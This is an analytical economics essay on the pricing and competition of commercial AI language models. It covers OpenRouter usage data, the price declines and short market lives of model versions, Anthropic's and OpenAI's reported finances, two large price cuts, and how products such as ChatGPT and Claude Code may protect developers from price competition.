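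Some of this movement is between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. These customers apparently saw the new Claude as a replacement for the old one, but didn't see OpenAI's or Google's models that way. This makes Claude look more like a brand than a commodity, at least over the few weeks that Demirer and colleagues examined.

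Large enterprises probably switch models more slowly than even the loyal customers on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues note that companies which have tested and approved a system built on one model have to repeat that work before they can switch to another.

### Falling prices and short lives

As Gandal did for spreadsheets, Zhang and colleagues tracked prices with quality (capability, speed and other features) held fixed. They found that prices fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, which halves the price of a given level of capability in under seven months. Demirer and colleagues report a much faster fall, about a thousandfold in two years for a model as good as GPT-4. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of capability, which few customers may be using, while Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to popular models.

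Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divided models into three tiers by price and fitted a steady rate of decline to each.

| Tier, by price per million input tokens | Time for the price to halve | Share of price variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, below $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid-tier, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship, above $5 | No clear trend | 3% |

The results fit the idea that cheap models face the strongest price competition, but they are weak evidence for it. Du used only 62 prices across all three tiers, and even the best trend leaves most of the variation unexplained. The tiers are also defined by price. A new flagship that costs less than $5 counts as a mid-tier model, so the average flagship price can't fall below $5 however strong the competition is.

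Most of the fall in prices comes from new models. A closed model usually keeps its launch price for as long as it is on sale, and loses customers to competitors instead of getting cheaper. In the average week of 2025, 0.9% of closed models on OpenRouter changed price, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% of open-weight models.

Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens, using weekly data on 358 model versions. They counted each release as a separate version because its weights don't change afterwards, so any loss of customers must come from the other versions on sale. The typical frontier version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Developers stopped offering versions after a median of sixteen months, when little of that share remained.

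Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely Zhang and colleagues assumed that one company's models compete with each other. Claude 3.7, by contrast, took most of its customers from the older Claude, but that example covers only the weeks around one release, while a typical version faces dozens of rival releases during its life.

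The speed depends on how much better models help with the work:

weekly loss of share ≈ buyers' sensitivity to capability × rivals' weekly improvement × (1 − the version's own share)

For programming, Zhang and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 3.03 and an improvement of 1.04 units a year, where a unit is one standard deviation of capability across models. A version with 3% of the market should then lose:

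3.03 × (1.04 ÷ 52) × 0.97 ≈ 0.059, or about 6% of its share each week

A version's share actually fell by about 8% a week, which halves it in nine weeks. In role-play, the share took 29 weeks to halve, and in translation it did not measurably decline. The formula was about right for the typical use but wrong for translation, where it also predicted a steady loss.

These buyers don't choose mainly on price. Across all uses, a model one standard deviation more capable than another attracted about fifteen times as much usage at the same price. A seller with a better model can therefore charge extra for it, as Anthropic does. That lasts only until someone releases a better one, because an OpenRouter customer has much less to lose by leaving than a Lotus customer with years of macros did.

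Some of a developer's skill and research carries over from one release to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this inherited capability loses roughly 40–50% of its value a year, far more slowly than a single version does. A company can stay near the top for years, but only if it keeps paying for new models.

So far, growth in total spending on OpenRouter has softened the effect on revenue. Spending grew about twelvefold, so among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version earned only 8% less than at the start. If spending had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, that version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%. Once growth slows, a developer may have only a few months to earn back what it spent on training a model.

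## What Anthropic and OpenAI can charge

OpenRouter's records show what customers pay for models, but not what it costs to serve them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, provided the first detailed accounts from a leading American developer in October 2026. An amendment a week later added results for July to September. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, that OpenAI was preparing its own share sale but had filed its prospectus confidentially. The figures for OpenAI therefore come from leaked accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified.

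As far as outsiders can tell, both companies charge well above the cost of running their models. After paying for research and training, Anthropic roughly breaks even, while OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025.

### The newest model and last year's ability

The price of a developer's best model has not collapsed. These are list prices per million tokens:

| Model | On sale | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
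| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | $15.00 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5.00 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15.00 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5.00 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $10.00 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | $4.00 | $20 |

OpenAI's main model cost three times as much per output token in July 2026 as it had the previous August. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in November 2025, but later introduced Fable, a more capable line of models, at twice the price of Opus.

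A fixed level of ability got much cheaper over the same period. GPT-5 came out eight months after o1, was better, and cost 83% less per output token. Opus 4.5 came out six months after Opus 4 and was better at a third of the price. Customers who were satisfied with last year's best model could therefore cut their bills sharply, but those who always wanted the newest model could not count on any saving. This is how quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter could fall by 71% a year without ruining the leading companies.

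Subscription prices have hardly changed. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since 2023. Sacra's analyst profile, *Anthropic*, lists Claude Pro at the same price and plans with higher usage limits at $100 and $200. But a seller can change how much use a subscription includes without changing its price, so the monthly fee doesn't reliably show what customers pay for a given amount of work.

Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the cuts reduced revenue from the same usage by about 3.4%. Four quarters of similar cuts would lower prices by about 13%. The estimate leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper model, but it suggests that Anthropic faced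 pressure to cut prices and was not forced into a price war.

### Two cuts of 80%

Closed developers usually lower prices by releasing a new model. OpenAI has twice made a very large cut to the price of a model already on sale. These cuts are a better test of how competition can affect prices, because the product stayed the same.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On 10 June it cut these prices to $2 and $8. The company said that it was exactly the same model and that it had improved the software that ran it. If that is the full explanation, the cost of running o3 must have fallen a very long way in eight weeks. Consider a seller with no close rivals whose sales fall by the same amount for each extra dollar on the price. Its most profitable price is:

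monopoly price = (a + c) / 2

Here a is the price at which the last buyer stops buying and c is the cost per unit. When the cost falls by a dollar, this seller lowers its price by only 50 cents. To cut the output price by $32, its costs would have to fall by $64, which is more than it had been charging. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible under other patterns of demand. If a 1% price change always changes the quantity bought by the same percentage, price moves in proportion to cost, and an 80% price cut needs an 80% cost saving. OpenAI did not say how much it had saved.

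The new price was also very close to a competitor's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model of similar ability, cost $1.25 and $10 for all but the longest requests. A customer who used three million input tokens and one million output tokens would have paid:

| Model | Bill |
|---|---|
| o3 before the cut | $70.00 |
| o3 after the cut | $14.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $13.75 |

Competition therefore probably determined how far OpenAI cut the price, and better software made the cut affordable. If OpenAI was short of computers, the software may also have given it a reason to cut the price, because running o3 more efficiently would have let it serve more customers with the same machines, and it would have needed a lower price to attract them.

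The second case is GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by more than 80% in 2026. Tunguz thought the aim was to win market share, and Sacra likewise describes OpenAI's price cuts as competition for developers. Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in the week ending 18 August, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Luna's rank doesn't show that the cut raised profits, because after an 80% cut a seller has to sell five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue, and pay to run the model for all of them. OpenAI may have accepted lower profits on Luna to keep developers from choosing open-weight models, or its costs may have fallen by a similar percentage. We can't tell how much each contributed without knowing OpenAI's cost per token.

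### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue between January and September 2026, about seven times the $4.6 billion it earned in the whole of 2025. The table's figures come from the company's filings, with compute costs for the first two quarters calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
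| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is almost no help in judging pricing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that $94.3 billion of it came from loans that would convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, those shares became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although no cash left the company.

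Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge and share-based pay, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Both margins are far below the 58% that Microsoft earns in the division that sells Office.

Gross margin would be more useful for judging pricing power, but compute costs give only a rough guide to it, because they cover training and research as well as inference. After paying for all its compute, Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left in the second quarter and 42% in the third. It used some of that compute for training, so the share left after inference alone must have been higher. Gross margin would be lower than that share, because it also subtracts other direct costs, such as customer support and payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

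For OpenAI, the leaked accounts allow an estimate of the gross margin itself. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion for computing and other services that count as cost of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Microsoft's share of that cost at about 81%. Together with revenue of $13.07 billion, these figures give:

cost of revenue ≈ $6.05 billion ÷ 0.81 ≈ $7.5 billion

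gross margin ≈ ($13.07 billion − $7.5 billion) ÷ $13.07 billion ≈ 43%

If models already sold at the cost of running them, as in Bertrand's theory, gross margins would be close to zero. OpenAI's estimated margin is higher than one would expect from a commodity, but well below what mature software companies earn.

### Why a profitable model can belong to a company that loses money

OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than three times its estimated gross profit. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) shows that revenue grew from $3.7 billion the year before to $13 billion, but the company's losses grew too. A company that earned a good profit on every model could still report losses this large, so they don't prove the common claim that AI companies sell each answer at a loss, though it may be true.

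Suppose a developer trains a model one year and sells it the next. Each model brings in three times what it cost to train, and inference costs half the revenue. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of inference | Cost of training the next model | Company's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |
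| 3 | 12 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 8 | +4 |

Every model here earns 1.5 times its training cost. The company still loses money for three years, because it pays for a more expensive successor while selling the current model. It becomes profitable in year 4, when training costs stop growing.

In this example, if a rival forced the price of a model down by more than a sixth, the same usage would no longer pay for the model's training, and selling more models at the same margin would not fix this.

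It also depends on training costs levelling off before the money runs out. At a gross margin of 43%, OpenAI would have needed revenue of about $45 billion to cover its 2025 research budget alone, 3.4 times what it took in. Anthropic's second quarter is more encouraging for the industry, because the company made an operating profit after paying for that quarter's research and training. But a competitor could overtake a developer that cut its training budget to become profitable, so research is a continuing cost.

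### Pricing power when computers are scarce

In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis made one of the strongest cases for Anthropic's pricing power. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) wrote in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that Anthropic led the market for business customers and was serving them profitably. They expected it to spend its profits on better models, which would extend its lead over both closed and open competitors. If it kept executing well, they expected it to become the first company worth $6 trillion.

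The third quarter was less impressive than this suggests. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, above the $1 billion in their title, but on the ordinary measure it made a loss. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the adjusted margin fell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a few months without a clear lead were enough to slow growth, much as the short model lives on OpenRouter would predict. But 47% growth in three months is still extraordinary, and growth would probably have slowed anyway as revenue got larger.

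A shortage of computers is another reason to expect high prices. A company that can't serve more customers has no reason to undercut its rivals, as in Kreps and Scheinkman's model. Anthropic was clearly short of capacity in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which attributes the quarter's operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute that cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under longer contracts. The $5.0 billion was about half of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter.

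But scarcity raises the developer's costs as well as its prices. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute costs rose by $4.3 billion. About 80 cents of each extra dollar went to computing, compared with 32 cents in the previous quarter. Some of the extra computing was for training, so this figure overstates the cost of serving new customers. Even so, much of the benefit of the shortage seems to have gone to the companies that owned the computers.

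Evans, like Narayanan and Kapur, expects the shortage to end. Anthropic is also preparing for cheaper capacity. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that about half of this is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. If the $69.8 billion were Anthropic's whole compute bill for that year, it would need about $120 billion in revenue to keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

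Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft. The payments begin when the planes arrive, whether or not anyone fills the seats. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess demand. If it guesses too high, the computers are already paid for and answering another request costs very little, so almost any price is better than leaving them idle. If several developers overbuilt at the same time, prices could fall well below the full cost of the service, as they did in telecoms around 2000.

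So the shortage probably supports prices for now, but it is a weak basis for lasting pricing power. When it ends, developers will have cheaper computers and a stronger reason to compete for customers. Future margins will also be harder to compare with those of 2026, because Anthropic is moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment directly, which accountants treat more like an investment.

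### What customers do about high bills

Business customers were complaining about the cost of AI before Anthropic's prospectus came out. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described corporate America as entering "sticker shock". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that they had not got the value they expected from AI.

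Customers spent more despite these complaints. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then, even after counting those who left or cut back. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million.

Customers who spend heavily may still not be loyal, however. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they can often cut back without cancelling anything. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic has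 made much firmer commitments to its suppliers than its customers have made to it.

Losing its largest customers would hurt Anthropic most. The top five accounted for about 25% of revenue over the nine months, though none exceeded 10%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half of the year, so Anthropic was becoming less dependent on them. It still relied on the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft for more than 40% of revenue. These companies resell competing models, and Google also develops its own. The prospectus does not show how much Anthropic pays each of them, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's price goes to distributors.

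A customer who wants to save money can use the expensive model only where it is needed. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on Claude Fable, and four-fifths of that goes on easy work. It could send the easy work to a cheaper model:

| Where the easy work goes | Cost of hard work | Cost of easy work | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Claude Sonnet, at a fifth of the price | $20,000 | $16,000 | $36,000 |
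| An open-weight model, at a twentieth | $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |

The calculation assumes that each model uses the same number of tokens and that the customer can tell easy work from hard. In both cases Anthropic keeps the customer and still charges full price for Fable, but loses most of the revenue. It therefore needs good cheap models of its own. If the customer chooses Sonnet for the easy work, Anthropic keeps $36,000 a month, compared with $20,000 if the customer chooses the open-weight model. Moving the easy work from Sonnet to the open-weight model would save the customer only another $12,000 a month, which might not justify approving and maintaining a second supplier.

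Some customers have gone further and built their own models on open weights. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company with enough users can afford the engineering, and it no longer has to pay a closed developer for requests its own model can handle.

Customers can have reasons other than price to switch model developers. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. The move didn't lower the price of frontier models in general. The industry can remain profitable when one closed developer loses a customer to another, provided the developers don't start a price war.

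### Which customers get discounts

High-value users and price-sensitive ones want different things from a seller, which can't easily tell them apart. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) studies this problem. In the paper, customers differ in their tasks and in how much a model's mistakes hurt them. The seller offers a menu of plans and lets customers choose. The best menu can be a fixed fee plus a charge for usage, with higher mark-ups for heavier users.

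The seller has to stop its most valuable customers from choosing a cheap plan. An example with invented numbers shows how this limits its prices and what happens when an open-weight rival appears. The seller has ten light users, five moderate users and one heavy user. Its Light, Standard and Large plans cost it $12, $20 and $60 to supply.

| Customer | Plan | Value to the customer | Price without an open rival | Price with an open rival |
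|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | $25 | $25 | None: customer leaves |
| Middling | Standard | $60 | $55 | $35 |
| Heavy | Large | $250 | $205 | $185 |

If the seller has no rival, light users pay all that their plan is worth to them. A middling user values the Light plan at $30 and would gain $5 by buying it, so the Standard plan must offer that user a gain of at least $5. The heavy user values the Standard plan at $100 and would gain $45 by buying it at $55. The Large plan must offer at least the same gain, so it can cost at most $205.

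Suppose an open-weight model gives a light user a benefit of $15 after all costs, a middling user $25 and the heavy user $30. A light user would then pay the closed seller at most $10, which doesn't cover the $12 cost, so the seller stops serving light users. It can keep the middling users by cutting their price to $35. The heavy user still gains more from the seller's plans than from the open model, but the price cut makes the Standard plan more attractive, so the seller has to cut the price of the Large plan by $20 too. The seller's total profit falls from $450 to $200.

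Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin predict this pattern, in which an open rival takes the low-value users and forces discounts for middling ones. In the example, the middling users get 36% off and the heavy user only 10%. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, similarly forecasts a two-tier market in which customers would pay a high price for closed models on the most demanding work and use cheap models for the rest.

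Among Sonnet, Opus and Fable, Anthropic has cut prices most on Sonnet, which is the cheapest and faces the most competition from open-weight models. Sonnet models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens throughout 2025, and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, a third less. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1, the most capable of the three, costs the same as Fable 5.

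These are only three price changes, and they would look the same if Anthropic had found it easier to cut the cost of running its smaller models. They also don't show which work will need Fable next year. Open-weight models keep improving, so Anthropic can keep charging Fable's price only if it keeps finding tasks that the cheaper models can't yet do.

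## ChatGPT and Claude Code as products built on models

Most people who use ChatGPT never choose a model, because OpenAI decides which one answers each request. Narayanan and Kapur expect products like this to protect AI companies from price competition, because customers may stay with a product even when several models could power it. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. In early 2026 Anthropic still earned more from its API, but its programming product, Claude Code, was growing very quickly.

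### ChatGPT's lead depends on the measure

In December 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against calling this double the February figure of 50 million, because that figure left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the number left out at more than 9 million paying business users. If they are added to the February figure and OpenAI counted the same way both times, paying users grew by about 70% in nine months, and their share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%.

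ChatGPT is well ahead of its rivals on every measure, but the size of its lead varies widely. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives shares of monthly users estimated by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives shares of website visits, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) adds sessions in mobile apps. The last row of the table comes from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), a survey of American adults.

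| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% | Under 5% |
| Website visits, October 2026 | 57% | 25% | 12% | – |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 | 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | Not counted |
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% | 14% |

ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by The American Bazaar. The shares appear to come from adding up the users of every service, so a person who uses two chatbots counts twice. When a ChatGPT user tries Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls even if that person uses ChatGPT as much as before.

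ChatGPT's users also spend more time with it. *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's own summary (Huang, 2026), gives averages of about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these by the numbers of users gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spent with the three. This figure is rough, because the user counts include website visitors and the minutes may not, but it helps explain how ChatGPT can have four-fifths of the sessions with under half the users.

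### An input box and an output box

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), Evans argued that ChatGPT's lead was fragile because a chatbot, like a browser, is just an input box and an output box. Its maker can improve the model, as a browser maker can improve the engine, but has few ways to make the product different. Evans thinks the last successful new ideas in browsers were tabs and an address bar that also searches. When people can't tell products apart, brand and distribution matter more, and Google and Meta have far more distribution than OpenAI.

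Evans also doubted that most users cared much about ChatGPT. Only 5% paid for it, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Someone who uses a chatbot that little won't notice small differences between models or gain much from its memory of past conversations. Memory does make a chatbot harder to leave, but it isn't a network effect, because one person's history doesn't improve ChatGPT for anyone else.

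The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in Willison (2024), compared OpenAI with Netscape. He argued that investors in 1995 were right about the web but wrong to think Netscape was a good way to bet on it. He expected AI models to become a "commodity technology layer" and doubted that OpenAI's breakthrough product would make it a lasting giant.

By one measure, ChatGPT lost share faster than Netscape did. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts its share of visits to AI websites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. Netscape Navigator's share took almost two years to fall from over 80% to 55%. ChatGPT's decline then stopped. In Momentic's figures, its share rose for several months before slipping by 0.8 points in October. Its total sessions began to grow again in July after a flat year.

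ChatGPT had 61 billion of those sessions in September, or about 50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. That average of nearly two a day suggests that ChatGPT has become a habit for many people. But a minority of heavy users can raise the average a lot, so Evans's point about the typical user may still hold.

Users have shown they can leave quickly. In early 2026 OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, which Anthropic had declined to partner with. In the week of 9 March, people uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate. Many of them seem to have moved to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for the first five days of March. Even so, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May.

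Most people seem to stick with one AI product. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large developer's chatbot, according to the investment firm a16z, and only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Cursor. Apptopia (2026) found in February that about 20% of people who used AI apps had at least two, and that the number was growing. Habit can keep someone using a free chatbot, but these figures don't measure how many subscribers would stay if the price doubled.

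The price of ChatGPT Plus is better evidence against the Netscape comparison. Netscape made Navigator free about three years after releasing it, whereas ChatGPT Plus still costs $20 a month after almost four years. OpenAI also has some legal protection that Netscape lacked, because Judge Mehta's 2025 order forbids Google from signing exclusive contracts for its Gemini app.

### What bundling has done for Google, Meta and Microsoft

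Google has gained the most from distribution. Gemini's share of visits to AI websites rose from under 9% in June 2025 to about 27% in May 2026, according to Similarweb. Huang attributes this growth to Gemini's place on Android phones and in Google's other services. Microsoft's Edge gained only about six points of desktop browsing in more than six years, even though it came with Windows. One likely reason for the difference is that many people were choosing their first chatbot, as PC buyers in the 1990s were choosing their first browser.

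But owning a popular platform is no guarantee of success. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports how much each assistant's monthly app audience in the United States grew over a year:

| Assistant | Growth in US app users | Its owner's main platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | +435% | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Claude | +349% | None |
| ChatGPT | +87% | None |
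| Gemini | +31% | Android, Google Search |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | −31% | Windows, Office |

Claude has no phone operating system or search engine behind it, but it grew more than ten times as fast as Gemini. Small services can grow quickly in percentage terms, so the table exaggerates the success of both Claude and Meta AI. It probably also leaves out people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Copilot inside Word.

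The bundled assistants did better in Pew's survey, which asked about any use at all. In February, 17% of American adults used Copilot and 14% used Meta AI, compared with 6% for Claude. Sensor Tower's worldwide figures for May put Claude well ahead of Meta AI. The sources cover different places and months, but their results would be consistent if bundling leads people to try an assistant more often than to rely on it.

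Google can also take business from ChatGPT without anyone opening Gemini. Its AI-written answers appear on nearly four in ten American searches, and 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. A person who gets a good answer on the search page has less reason to ask a chatbot, and none of the market shares above include that as a gain for Google.

### Charging for an agent when a rival's is free

In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each released a personal agent that can browse the web, send emails and buy things for its user. Meta's agent, Muse, came out on 8 September and reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). Muse is free, and *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI's agent, Dots, was at first available only to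 people paying $100 a month.

OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company attributed the move to efficiency gains in its models. A month earlier, its head of consumer products had called the agent's features "compute-heavy" and said a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. Competition from Muse gave OpenAI another reason to widen access, much as Google's prices had given it another reason to cut the price of o3.

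OpenAI made the agent Dots cheaper to run partly by changing the models it uses. Dots started on GPT-6 Astra, and in November OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that need less computing. One of its new models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on demanding everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own measurements.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends the agent tasks that cost $14 to run on the older model. If the cheaper model does them equally well for $2, OpenAI's margin on that subscriber rises from $6 to $18. A customer paying by the token could switch to the cheaper model and keep most of the $12 saving. A company that sells subscriptions can therefore profit when models become cheap and interchangeable, as long as its product is hard to replace. Rivals can buy or build cheap models too, so if the products are also interchangeable, competition will eventually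 force companies to pass the saving on to users.

Some users do care which model they get. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in 2025, so many people protested at losing its tone and "personality" that the company brought it back. They were content to use the old model inside ChatGPT, but their attachment to it helped OpenAI keep them only because no other company could offer it.

ChatGPT is still more like a browser than like Excel. Eleven in twelve users pay nothing, starting over with a rival takes a few minutes, and much of the competition is over distribution. Like Netscape, OpenAI has no older business, such as Google's search advertising, to pay for its product. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to raise another $20 billion. OpenAI began testing advertisements early that year, partly to cover the cost of users who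 don't pay. Advertising would bring it closer to how Google makes money from Chrome.

The hundred million people who do pay are the best evidence against this comparison. Netscape stopped charging for Navigator after browsers of similar quality became free, but people still pay for ChatGPT even though there are good free chatbots. One reason may be that chatbots cost money to run, so every company limits what free users can do with its best models, and a heavy user can't get the equivalent of a paid plan for free. That would change if Google or Meta decided to give much more away, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer.

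### What builds up around a coding agent

In *Unbundling AI* (2023), Evans compared ChatGPT with Excel because both give a new user a blank space that could do almost anything, and many people don't know what to do with it. Excel helps by offering templates, and entire companies have grown up to do the work of one template better. A small business could manage its invoices in Excel, for example, or buy QuickBooks. Evans expected specialised products to take over many uses of ChatGPT in the same way. He did not mean that ChatGPT would be as hard to leave as Excel.

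He also noticed that Excel users built a document they could inspect and edit, while ChatGPT users asked a question, got an answer and started again. Chatbot users in 2023 therefore had much less to lose by switching products than a company with years of spreadsheets and macros.

Claude Code leaves much more behind. A programmer describes a change, and the software asks Claude what to do, opens the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and sends the results back to the model until the work is done. OpenAI's Codex works in a similar way. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that the software around the model accounts for much of the quality that users see in these products. Over months of use, a company also sets up the agent to suit its own work:

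| What builds up | Example | Can the company take it to a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | New features in the company's app | Yes, it is ordinary code in the company's own files |
| Instructions | "Never change the payments database directly" | Mostly, though another model may need different wording |
| Tests | Checks that run after every change | Yes |
| Connections | Access to the bug tracker and customer records | Partly, because the company must set up logins and access rules again |
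| Permissions | Which commands the agent may run without asking | The company has to review them again |
| Memory | Notes on past decisions and mistakes | Only if the company can export it |
| Staff habits | Knowing which jobs the agent does badly | Only in part |

Claude Code differs from Excel most in the work it produces. An Excel macro needs Excel, or a program that closely imitates it, but code written with Claude Code runs just as well after the customer cancels. Other programmers can also work on that code with any agent, so nobody needs Claude Code just because their colleagues or suppliers use it.

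A company's own tests can make switching harder or easier. Taboga counts them as a switching cost, because staff may have tuned them to one model's behaviour. But good tests also let a company give two agents the same job and see within hours which does it better. Without them, it would have to trust a rival's reputation or spend weeks finding out.

### Evidence for the five protections

Narayanan and Kapur describe five ways AI companies could protect themselves by selling products. The first, which they call embedding, covers most of the table above. Leaving a product gets harder as a customer's memory, documents and working processes build up inside it, even if the model is easy to replace. OpenAI sells a feature that lets ChatGPT search a company's internal information, and in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that works alongside a whole team. Narayanan and Kapur think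 an agent that holds a company's unwritten knowledge could become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired".

That is still a forecast. Most of the important data sits in older systems from companies such as Salesforce and SAP, and AI developers can't easily get at it, so they hope to control the agents that connect those systems. If open standards make the connecting software easy to replace, the customers and the consultants who set it up may benefit more than the AI developers.

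The ninefold rise in what Anthropic's existing customers spent over a year doesn't show how many of them stayed, because it combines retention with growth in spending. The rise would have been about the same if customers responsible for 30% of the original spending had left and the rest had spent 13 times as much. A better measure of retention would be the share of companies still using Claude Code a year after adopting it.

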